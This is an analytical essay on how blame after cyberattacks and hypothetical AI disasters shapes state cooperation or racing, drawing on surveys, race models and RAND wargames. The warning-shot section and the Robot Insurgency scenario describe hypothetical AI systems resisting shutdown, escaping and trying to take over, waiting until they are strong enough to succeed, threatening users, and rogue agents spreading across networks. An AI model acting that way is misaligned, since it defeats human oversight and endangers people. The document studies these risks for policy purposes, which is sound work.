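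Technical evidence may identify a group of hackers without showing who gave them orders. To find that out, governments usually depend on their own spying. After hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures in November 2014, the FBI took less than four weeks to blame North Korea. Several independent experts found the published evidence thin. Newspapers later reported that American intelligence had been inside North Korean networks for years, which would explain why officials were so confident and said so little about their reasons.

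Ministers then have to decide whether to name the culprit publicly. An accusation can warn other victims and justify sanctions, but it may also reveal how the accuser knows, and the accuser looks weak if it takes no action. Governments often wait until allies are ready to join them. NotPetya, a destructive program, spread from Ukraine in June 2017 and cost companies around the world billions of dollars, but the United States and Britain did not blame Russia until February 2018. The delay reflects politics as well as detective work, and a government that had decided who was responsible within days might still describe an attack as unattributed for months.

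The accused government nearly always denies responsibility. Admitting it would invite sanctions and claims under international law, and would confirm which of its methods the victim had found. Denial carries little risk while the proof stays secret. In July 2025 hackers broke into about 100 organizations through Microsoft's SharePoint software, and Google and Microsoft linked some of the activity to China. China's foreign ministry called for international cooperation and a fair approach. *China rejects U.S. accusations amid cyberattack probe* (2025), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, added that investigators had found no clear evidence. China also makes accusations, and earlier that year police in Harbin named three people they said were American agents who had hacked the Asian Winter Games.

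A denial can also help the accuser. If the other government denies an attack, nobody has to treat it as an act of war, and talks on other subjects can continue. This may be one reason so few cyberattacks have led to anything worse than sanctions. Most have also killed nobody, which may be another reason.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The United States publicly blamed China for hacking before the two countries reached their most important agreement on the subject. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from companies that made steel, solar panels and nuclear plants. China denied the charges and walked out of a joint working group on cyber issues, ending the only regular talks on the subject.

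The talks restarted only after a more serious threat. In August 2015, a few weeks before Xi was to visit Washington, American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to help each other's investigations and to set up regular ministerial talks with a hotline.

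Xi admitted nothing, and the promise covered both countries. It suited the United States especially well, because American officials maintained that they did not steal secrets for American companies, so they would give up nothing. They were careful to leave ordinary spying out of it. That summer they had discovered that hackers they believed to be Chinese had taken the personal records of about 22 million people from the government's personnel office. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said you had to salute the Chinese for it and that the United States would have done the same given the chance.

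The promise had some effect, though it is unclear how much. The security company FireEye counted roughly sixty intrusions a month by groups based in China in early 2013 and fewer than ten in the spring of 2016. The decline began in 2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the criminal charges or Xi's reorganization of the army may have caused much of it. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018, with the trade war under way, American officials were saying that China had broken the promise.

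As with the Chernobyl conventions, a general rule about future conduct let the accused agree without confessing. But this time there was no treaty organization to help. The United States relied on the threat of sanctions, which worked partly because Xi wanted a successful visit and because the sanctions would have hit real companies. Such bargaining would be harder after a disaster that had killed hundreds of people, because the public might see any deal with the accused as a reward.

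### Experiments on blame and certainty

Survey experiments can test one part of this more cleanly than history can, because researchers describe an attack to people, vary a detail at random and compare the answers. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (*Journal of Peace Research*, 2024), Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and colleagues gave 2,025 Americans pairs of imaginary attacks on the United States. In one example, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies were 70 per cent certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40 per cent certain that Britain was responsible for the other. The scenarios also varied the proposed retaliation and the chance that the conflict would escalate. Participants chose whether to retaliate, and against whom.

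Americans' support for retaliation fell as the culprit became less certain, and they gave allies more benefit of the doubt than rivals when the evidence was weak. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats, according to Georgia Tech. These findings are the most direct evidence here on how people respond when the culprit is disputed.

Timing may matter as well. In *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), Hedgecock and Sukin varied how certain the attribution was, how soon it came, whether the attack was digital or physical, and how much damage it did. They argue that doubt and delay over who carried out an attack affect support for retaliation more than the weapon or the damage does. If so, a year-long investigation would considerably reduce support for retaliation, provided that officials don't name a suspect in the first week.

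Kreps's experiment, in *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, found that damage mattered more. Cyberattacks that killed Americans raised support for air strikes far more than attacks that only cost money. An attribution that both political parties accepted had a smaller effect, but it increased support for a wider range of responses. The two results differ less than they appear to, because the size of an effect depends on which alternatives the researchers offer. Participants who read about deaths were comparing them with lost money, while those who read about certainty may have been comparing 95 per cent with 50 per cent. The finding about deaths is more worrying for a blackout that kills several hundred people.

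Agreement between the parties is rare outside an experiment. After Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 election, Obama and several leading Republican senators wanted strong measures, while Trump, then president-elect, said Russia's role was unclear. When hackers were discovered in December 2020 to have entered government networks through software from the company SolarWinds, Trump played down the breach and suggested that China might be responsible, though Pompeo had just blamed Russia. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, which tests how endorsements from politicians, intelligence agencies and independent experts affect belief in such accusations, finds that Americans are most polarized about the threat from Russia.

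During the first Covid-19 lockdown in the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,186 people could reduce a stranger's payment at no cost to themselves. Participants who were first prompted to think about Covid-19 were more hostile towards foreigners, particularly those from Asia. The prompt did not accuse anyone, so the participants seem to have chosen a target themselves.

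Public opinion only loosely limits what governments do. After the SolarWinds hack was discovered, politicians of both parties called for retaliation, but The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reported a survey in which the public was highly sceptical of retaliating. Biden still imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten diplomats in April 2021. About two thirds of Americans told pollsters in 2023 that Covid-19 had probably come from a laboratory, but the government did not punish China for it. Public opinion matters more when leaders are considering military force. When Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked members of the Israeli parliament about an imaginary crisis, those who read that the public favoured military action were more willing to support it, and thought that defying the public would be politically damaging.

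The experiments also don't account for governments withholding how certain their intelligence agencies are. A researcher tells participants that the agencies are 40 per cent certain, but after a real attack, officials decide whether to publish that figure, and a politician can leave it out, as Cotton did when welcoming the CIA's finding on Covid-19. People who would have opposed retaliation at 40 per cent may never learn that the evidence was so weak.

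## Arguments about AI warning shots, 2019 to 2026

The first people to write about AI warning shots pictured AI systems misbehaving badly enough to frighten people, and asked whether this would happen in time. They were not thinking about rival states. Later writers hoped that frightened governments would cooperate, and critics then asked what governments would do if they blamed each other.

### From a passing remark to a common hope

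Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, briefly mentioned warning shots in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected societies to hand more and more work to automated systems that might one day fail together. He thought people would broadly understand the danger but struggle to say how large it was, and that reducing it could be expensive, so they might not respond until they had "a clear warning shot". He added that if engineers became good at catching small failures, there might never be a medium-sized one.

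His examples were an automated company that runs off with its investors' money and a law enforcement system that resists being shut down. He did not predict that such events would bring states together. Elsewhere in the post, he wrote that some states might put the brakes on AI and would then quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

A year later, Daniel Kokotajlo's *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (2020) defined a warning shot much more strictly, as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people in government and AI research who had dismissed the risk that AI could destroy humanity. He imagined a system with the abilities of a very clever politician that escapes and tries to take over the world, but takes over only North Korea. He thought this unlikely because few systems would be capable enough to scare people yet too weak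 to succeed, and a system that knew it was in that range would wait. He put the chance of one taking the gamble anyway at about 5 per cent.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post wrote that even Covid-19 would probably fail such a test for pandemics. The commenter predicted a run of smaller scandals instead, with AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. Kokotajlo agreed that a series of minor events was more likely to persuade sceptics than a single big one.

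At least one industry leader has since expressed this hope, according to a second-hand report. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of a leading AI company, whom he did not name, had privately described a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl as the best case because it "would get governments to regulate". Each government can regulate on its own, so even this best case would fall short of an agreement between rival states.

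Others now make a more modest case. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on a forum for people who work on AI risk, argues that partial or ambiguous signals are increasingly plausible, so people should decide in advance how to interpret them. It does not claim that warning shots are likely or that they would be enough. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic. It describes a hypothetical international coalition that monitors AI closely and learns from a near miss, but it compares today's developers to alchemists who watch one another go mad from a poison nobody has identified.

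### The best case for the hope

The best argument for expecting cooperation after a shock rests on self-interest, and most of it comes from *Against racing to AGI* (2025). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A race to build it makes an accident more likely, because each side cuts corners. A state that races may also lose, leaving its rival with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. An agreement with some limited form of inspection would reduce both dangers. The paper concludes that if the leading nations understand the risks of a race, cooperation is "far from unrealistic".

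On this view, governments lack an understanding of the risk more than a motive to act on it. Reports and speeches have had limited success in giving them that understanding, but a disaster might do so in a week.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar idea with two governments, a frontrunner and a laggard. If a government's estimate of the harm from losing control of AI exceeds its own threshold, it would rather pause than race, provided that the other pauses too. A shock that made the danger look worse could raise both estimates above their thresholds, so that both governments would prefer pausing together to racing.

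Both versions are weakest on what governments would learn from a disaster. If one happened in a rival's laboratory, ministers could conclude that advanced AI is dangerous. They could also conclude that the rival is careless with AI, without changing their view of their own laboratories.

### Five conditions, and two meanings of clear attribution

The newsletter that credited the International Atomic Energy Agency with the speed of the Chernobyl treaties compared that accident with Three Mile Island, the ozone hole and Covid-19. It proposed five conditions that make an international agreement likelier after a warning shot:

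- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to call governments together and draft a treaty
- clear attribution, which it defines as unambiguous evidence of causation
- harm that crosses borders, so that several countries have a stake
- political alignment, meaning incentives strong enough to outweigh the usual rivalries
- technical or legal solutions that are ready to use

AI does poorly by this standard. No AI body has both the technical knowledge and the diplomatic standing of the atomic agency, and it can be hard to tell whether a failure came from the model, the way a company deployed it or someone's misuse.

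The newsletter presents the list as a rough guide, which is reasonable with so few cases. Political alignment explains the least because it nearly restates the result, as great-power consensus does in Sears's theory.

Clear attribution can mean knowing what went wrong or knowing who did it. Scientists traced the ozone hole to a group of chemicals. American analysts traced the 1949 atomic test to the Soviet Union just as clearly, and that discovery helped lead to the hydrogen bomb. After Chernobyl, both the cause and the culprit were known, and governments still agreed on a duty to warn.

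An investigation can therefore satisfy the second condition and make the fourth harder to meet. Stronger evidence that a rival's laboratory caused a blackout makes it easier for politicians to demand punishment and harder for them to talk to the rival's officials. The newsletter is probably right that doubt about the origin of Covid-19 was a barrier to cooperation, but proof of a laboratory leak in the spring of 2020 would hardly have made American and Chinese officials more willing to work together.

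A finding that a rival state caused an AI disaster may also distract people from the dangers of AI itself. For example, if a hostile state used AI agents to black out cities during a wider crisis, the public would be angry mostly at that state, and voters might want more AI for defence.

Aviation offers a partial solution. Under international rules, the purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, and courts and governments deal with blame separately. AI investigators could likewise publish the technical cause before anyone settles who was responsible. That would be much harder after a suspected attack, when intelligence agencies would hold much of the evidence.

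### A race in which the size of the disaster does not matter

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar Tan (2026) makes the most direct case that a warning shot would not stop a race. Tan calls the central result the "suicide region". Tan cites Christiano's post as predicting that a limited disaster would bring global cooperation. Christiano did not go that far, though many people do hold that view.

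In the model, two states each want to deploy AGI. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. If the leader's system is safe, the leader gains a great deal and the follower gets little or nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. The figures in the last column below are invented, and the unit could be trillions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
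| V | Value of a safe AGI | 5 |
| π | Probability that the AGI is safe | 0.8 |
| D | Loss to each state if it is unsafe | 20 |
| I | The leader's cost of deploying it | 1 |
| S | The follower's share of V | 0 |
| L | The leader's expected payoff | −1 |
| F | The follower's expected payoff | −4 |

Safety improves with research according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research before deployment and λ is how fast researchers learn. The value of AGI, V, changes unpredictably over time t according to dV = μV dt + σV dZ, where dV is the change in V over a short interval dt, μ is the average growth rate (an interest rate r minus a yield δ), σ is the size of the random swings, and dZ is the random shock. Neither μ nor σ affects the result, which depends only on the payoffs at the moment of decision.

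The leader's payoff is its share of the prize, weighted by the chance that the system is safe, minus the expected loss from a catastrophe and the cost of deploying:

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The follower pays nothing to deploy but suffers the same catastrophe:

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

With the example's figures, L = 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = −1. The follower has no share of the prize, so F = −0.2 × 20 = −4. Both states expect to lose, but the leader expects to lose less.

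Next, Tan finds the point at which a state would be indifferent between leading and following, by setting L equal to F. The term −(1 − π)D appears on both sides, so it cancels. That leaves the value of AGI above which it is better to lead than to follow, written V_P*:

V_P* = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

In the example this is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. The size of the catastrophe does not appear in the formula because the state expects the same catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys first.

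A state that considered only its own gains and losses would use a different test and deploy only if L were above zero. That gives a second threshold, V_S*:

V_S* = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The upper threshold here is 5 / 0.8, or 6.25, so the suicide region runs from 1.25 to 6.25. An AGI worth 5 falls inside this region, so each state rushes to deploy it even though it expects to end up worse off. The paper rearranges two of its later formulas incorrectly, but these thresholds are correct.

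Now suppose that a frightening accident convinces both governments that the loss from a catastrophe would be 50 instead of 20. L falls to −7 and F to −10. Leading is still better by 3 and V_P* stays at 1.25, so in this model the accident makes both governments more afraid but no less eager to go first. V_S* rises to 13.75, which enlarges the suicide region.

### What blame would do to the race

So far both states have thought each other's systems equally safe. Tan then lets a state believe that its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. When the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading becomes:

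L − F = π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, the harm that a state thinks it would prevent by deploying before its less careful rival. D no longer cancels, so a larger catastrophe makes going first more attractive. If a state trusts its own system at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.6, the advantage of leading is 7 when D is 20 and 13 when D is 50. Tan concludes that a warning shot would speed up the race between states with such beliefs.

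Tan does not examine blame, but the formula can be extended to cover it. The last three rows below are an inference from the model and use invented probabilities for what a government might believe after an investigation. V stays at 5 and I at 1.

| What the government believes | π_self | π_rival | D | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20 | 7 |
| The danger is greater, but trust is unchanged | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50 | 13 |
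| The rival's laboratory was careless | 0.8 | 0.4 | 50 | 23 |
| All such systems share the flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.5 |
| Its own laboratory was careless | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50 | −3.5 |

Blaming the rival gives a state by far the strongest reason to hurry. A finding that every laboratory's systems share the flaw removes the premium and most of the advantage. A government that accepted its own laboratory was at fault would rather let the rival go first, but governments seldom accept such findings. If nobody could trace the cause of the disaster, each state might privately blame the other, and both would then have the strongest reason to hurry.

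A deliberate attack, by contrast, would reveal little about whether the rival can control its AI systems, since they did what the rival wanted, but it would reveal something about how the rival might use an AGI it controlled. In Tan's model, a state that loses to a rival with a safe AGI gets nothing. A government that had just been attacked would expect losing to be far worse than that, which would also make it keener to win.

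### Symmetry, waiting and winner takes all

Tan lists the assumption that both states face the same D as a limitation, but the cancellation requires only that each state suffer as much from its rival's catastrophe as from its own. That would clearly hold if AI destroyed humanity, but not for many smaller disasters. A laboratory accident that blacked out the developer's own cities, or brought lawsuits and sanctions, would harm the country responsible more than any other.

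To address this gap, Tan proposes that a developer deposit a large sum before deploying and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Tan calls this private cost D_private, and it raises the threshold for going first to (I + (1 − π)D_private) / ((1 − 2S)π). If D_private were 10 in the original example, the threshold would rise from 1.25 to 3.75. To make states as cautious as a planner who counted both sides' losses, D_private would have to equal 2D, which Tan admits nobody could pay if D were the loss from global ruin.

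A government that knew it would face heavy sanctions after an AI accident would have a reason to be careful beforehand. Reliable attribution might therefore make a first disaster less likely, even if it made other states respond with more hostility when one occurred.

The winner-takes-all assumption matters more. If the follower received half the value of AGI, V_P* would become infinite and nobody would rush. In the example, a share of about 44 per cent would be enough to match the planner's caution. Tan therefore favours treaties that promise the loser part of the gains, and accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments adopt such measures.

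No one knows whether AGI would give one state lasting control. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union kept its independence and built its own bomb. AGI might be more decisive than a few dozen bombs, particularly if it could rapidly improve itself. But a government that expected to catch up within a year or two would have much less reason to gamble.

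The most important omission is a payoff for the case in which both states wait. In the original example, a state that expects its rival to deploy will go first, because losing 1 is better than losing 4. But if both states waiting is worth zero, a state that expects its rival to wait will wait too, because zero is better than losing 1. Either outcome can be stable, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other to wait.

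The size of the disaster then matters again. If V were 7, a state would deploy even against a patient rival, for an expected gain of 0.6. If D rose from 20 to 50, the same decision would bring an expected loss of 5.4, so both states could prefer to wait. A 2025 RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues, which Tan discusses, has a similar result, in which cooperation becomes stable once the harm from an accident exceeds the advantage of moving first.

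Tan replies that the RAND model describes states that have not yet started racing, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes that the other will keep going. There is good reason to fear that waiting would break down, because if both states knew that deployment would become worthwhile when V reached 6.25, each would want to deploy just before the other, pushing the date earlier and earlier. But a larger D raises that threshold, so a shock could delay deployment even in this case.

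The underlying disagreement is over whether a government can tell that its rival is waiting. Tan thinks good monitoring would calm a race while both sides were far from AGI, but could intensify it near the end, because a state that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. A disaster can also reveal that a state is losing. If investigators traced an escaped system to a rival and found it far more capable than anyone had thought, they would be reporting both a laboratory accident and a technological surprise like Sputnik.

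### Sabotage as self-defence

Instead of racing or waiting, a state could try to stop its rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will do so. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

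In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens a state's survival, because the rival may dominate everyone if it keeps control and everyone may die if it doesn't. In either case, they write, "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

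The means form a ladder:

1. spying on a developer's staff and messages
2. covertly spoiling its training runs
3. openly attacking data centres or their power supply with malware
4. bombing them
5. threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the lower rungs of the escalation ladder would usually be enough. They want governments to explain the ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities.

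Under this argument, a danger to all humanity justifies one state attacking another's property. A government could readily use it after a laboratory accident abroad. Ministers would no longer have to argue that the rival might lose control of its AI, because the rival would just have done so. They could present sabotage as a benefit to everyone, including the rival's own citizens.

Hendrycks and colleagues do think states could cooperate. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban and nobody could verify it. But they think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, and they suggest that AI systems might do the inspections without revealing trade secrets. *Against racing to AGI* also allows that deterrence might give states time to reach an agreement. If so, a shock could lead first to threats and then to shared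 rules, as the Cuban missile crisis did.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the standoff would hold. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They argue that the standoff is stable only if states can see each other's projects clearly and can reliably disrupt them. Laboratories would need security that keeps out terrorists but not foreign spies. They expect the threat of sabotage to slow AI development, and they rate the risk of losing control as medium and the risk of war as high.

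Sabotage would also make accidents harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. That unpredictability could also make an accidental failure look like an attack. If states routinely sabotaged each other's training runs, a government whose own laboratory lost control of a system could plausibly blame a foreign state, whether or not sabotage was the cause.

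Barnett and Scher instead want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if leaders decide to. They also want emergency plans that would help governments draw the right lessons from a disaster. These measures would prepare the newsletter's fifth condition in advance. They would do little for the fourth, because a switch that works everywhere needs the consent of governments that may be blaming each other.

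### China as the threat in *Situational Awareness*

The best-known argument for an American race to superintelligence came before any such disaster. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted superintelligence by the end of the 2020s and wanted the American government to take charge of building it, in what he called the Project. He wrote, "Superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He worried most that China or another adversary would steal an AI that could do AI research just as progress was about to accelerate sharply.

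Aschenbrenner did consider accidents. His three principles were that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we must not screw it up". He dismissed a pause in a few words and argued that a comfortable lead would give American developers time to slow down and make their systems safe.

Gideon Futerman, who studies existential risk, replied the following month with an argument drawn from Sears. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger that AI poses to humanity, while three referred to a race with China. His larger claim was that such writing helps to create the race it presents as inevitable. He argued that if officials come to see supremacy in AI as necessary for national survival, they will not slow down once they have a lead, because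 they will go on fearing a rival after the evidence no longer supports it. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and Americans armed against a missile gap that did not exist.

Word counts are weak evidence, since a writer can mention humanity often and still recommend a race. Futerman's criticism also does not show that China would hold back if America did, which is the first thing Aschenbrenner's readers in government would ask. Futerman's argument about the race itself is a better answer. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival might go to war to stop it from being built. When neither side can be sure of winning, both have a reason not to build it. He conceded that there might be too little time to negotiate if superintelligence were only a few years away.

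Almost any AI disaster would fit Aschenbrenner's account. An attack by China would confirm it, an accident in a Chinese laboratory would show why America must build advanced AI first, and an accident in an American one would be a reason to move the work into a secure government project. Futerman's account, by contrast, depends on officials seeing AI itself as the danger, which is easiest when the failure is plainly technical and nobody can dismiss it as a foreigner's mistake.

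## Crisis exercises with officials, 2025 and 2026

Anyone modeling an AI race has to assume what a government will conclude from a disaster. In a crisis exercise, organizers describe an invented disaster to officials or experts and record what they recommend. RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the federal government, had run nine AI scenarios a total of 52 times by about October 2025, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total has since reached the hundreds. One scenario is especially useful here because, halfway through, the organizers changed their account of who or what was responsible for the disaster.

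### Robot Insurgency

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run took about two hours. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator acted as the national security adviser.

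| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current or former senior officials** | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| **Current or former government staff** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| **Senior analysts** | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| **Junior analysts** | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| **All** | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only the fourth group looked much like a real meeting of officials. In the third group, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised a point but not which groups, so readers cannot tell whether the officials and the analysts disagreed.

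The first turn begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. All four groups debated who the most likely culprit was, and their preferred response depended heavily on the answer.

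| Suspected attacker | Response the players preferred | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| **Terrorists** | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| **A rogue AI** | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation against an AI loose on both countries' networks. Such cooperation would probably mean telling Beijing which American systems were compromised, which no government would want to do if it expected a war. Acting on a wrong guess in the first days could therefore prevent the United States from responding correctly later.

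Not knowing whether more attacks were coming also pushed the players towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. In an earlier set of cyber wargames, by contrast, doubt about whether a government was behind the attack made players slower and more tentative, and one wanted to "hurry up and wait", according to a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025). The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of doubt, and a government would have both after an untraced AI disaster.

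In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. All four groups now said that international cooperation was vital and had to include China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI, set up before any such crisis so that officials on both sides would already understand the danger.

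This is the best evidence from any of the exercises that attribution can turn a rival into a partner. But the players cooperated to contain the agents. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that the players wanted, and none would limit the development of advanced AI in either country. At least some players in every run wanted plans for developing AI quickly for cyberdefence, and ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. The players had two hours and an emergency to deal with, so they may not have got round to longer-term limits. Even so, their response was only partly humanity-level, because they named the AI as the threat but did not propose restraining their own laboratories.

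### An AI with no known owner

In the second turn, the players learned which system had caused the event, but not the other two parts of an attribution: who had built the agents and whether anyone had released them on purpose. They asked for a way to trace the agents' origin or owner and to tell an accident from an attack. They wanted the owner's name partly to rally other countries against a potentially dangerous attacker.

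The players were willing to work with China against an AI that nobody had traced to China. If the agents had come from a laboratory in Shanghai, the players would have had a reason to cooperate with China, because the agents were still spreading, and a reason to punish it, because 26 Americans were dead. The exercise does not show which reason would have outweighed the other. A second turn that named an American company would have been as informative as one that named a Chinese laboratory.

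The exercise also lacked a control condition. Between the turns, the culprit became known and the danger grew much larger, so either change could explain why the players turned to Beijing. A fairer test would show some groups the global spread without naming the culprit, and name the culprit to other groups without the global spread. Smith and colleagues say that players in later runs may be able to attribute the attack quickly, which would be a step toward such a test. Other researchers already design wargames as experiments with large numbers of players. The team behind Tantalus, a game about deterring cyberattacks, described this approach in War on the Rocks.

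Another difficulty is that the organizers presented the attribution as fact. In a real crisis, responsibility could stay in doubt for years, as with the anthrax letters and Covid-19. Some U.S. advisers would suspect that China had used the supposedly rogue agents as a weapon, and Beijing might suspect the same of Washington.

The choice of players could have biased the results in either direction. Each played the head of an American department with American interests to protect, which should favour nationalized responses. But RAND looked partly for people who had worked on AI or expressed an interest in it, and they may take the idea of a rogue AI more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Nobody played China, so the results don't show whether it would have refused the proposed cooperation or cheated on it.

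### A Chinese breakthrough and an accidental pandemic

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND scenario in which American intelligence reports that China's leaders have approved a 200-billion-dollar programme to build AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already passed the threshold for AGI and asks the government for help. The scenario involves no deaths and no attack.

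Like the Soviet bomb and Sputnik, this is a shock about what a rival can do or soon will. But the players did not all want to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about the danger to humanity wanted to obstruct China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. They all had the same intelligence report, so the difference must have come largely from what they already believed. Sears's theory would predict this split.

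Players within the same imaginary American government also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Tan's model mostly assumes such an advantage, but the players' disagreement suggests that evidence about how long an AI lead lasts might calm a race as much as evidence about accidents.

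*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, more than twice as many as in Robot Insurgency. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic. Meanwhile, several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

One of the players' main disputes was whether to restrict AI models or focus on particular threatening actors. This resembles the choice between a humanity-level and a nationalized response, although a government can restrict models at home without agreement abroad. The players also debated what should trigger deterrence or escalation. Their highest priority was better monitoring for new diseases, which would help no matter who had made the virus.

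The scenario combined an accident with an arms race, so the players could not treat the release as merely a laboratory's mistake. This combination is probably realistic, since the Sverdlovsk leak also involved both. But it makes Viral Uplift a poor guide to how governments would treat an accident in ordinary civilian research.

### When someone plays China

Cooperation looks harder in games where another player has to agree to it. In Intelligence Rising, teams playing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies try to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, with almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

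The companies usually sided with their own governments, which produced an American bloc and a Chinese one. The losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted this behaviour in their paper on superintelligence, but in the games it went beyond covert sabotage. Players did reach agreements to slow down and focus on safety, usually because governments imposed them, but deception was common and trust was hard to maintain. Stealing AI models or research secrets was one of the most frequent moves in all the games.

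Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that the most important agreement would guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. A government that believed such a guarantee would have less to fear from losing the race.

These conclusions come from a specialist's structured interviews with three facilitators, who described patterns from memory as common or typical but did not count them. The game is built around a race, so it cannot show that a race would start by itself. It is still a useful correction to Robot Insurgency, where the players only had to recommend working with China.

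The scenario in a game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution was closer to an accident by a rival. According to a participant's account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, American congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese generals during a crisis over Taiwan. They agreed to switch on an AI system to defend their ships, provided that people gave the final order to fire. It malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some of the crew. American politicians demanded retaliation, American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Donald Trump came close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan.

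The organizers scripted the American reaction of treating a Chinese AI accident as an attack, so it shows what experienced game designers find plausible rather than how Americans would respond. The players decided how much control to give the machine, and every group kept a person in charge of firing throughout the crisis. Earlier Hoover games on AI and Taiwan ran from August 2023 to November 2024, with players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities, according to Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*.

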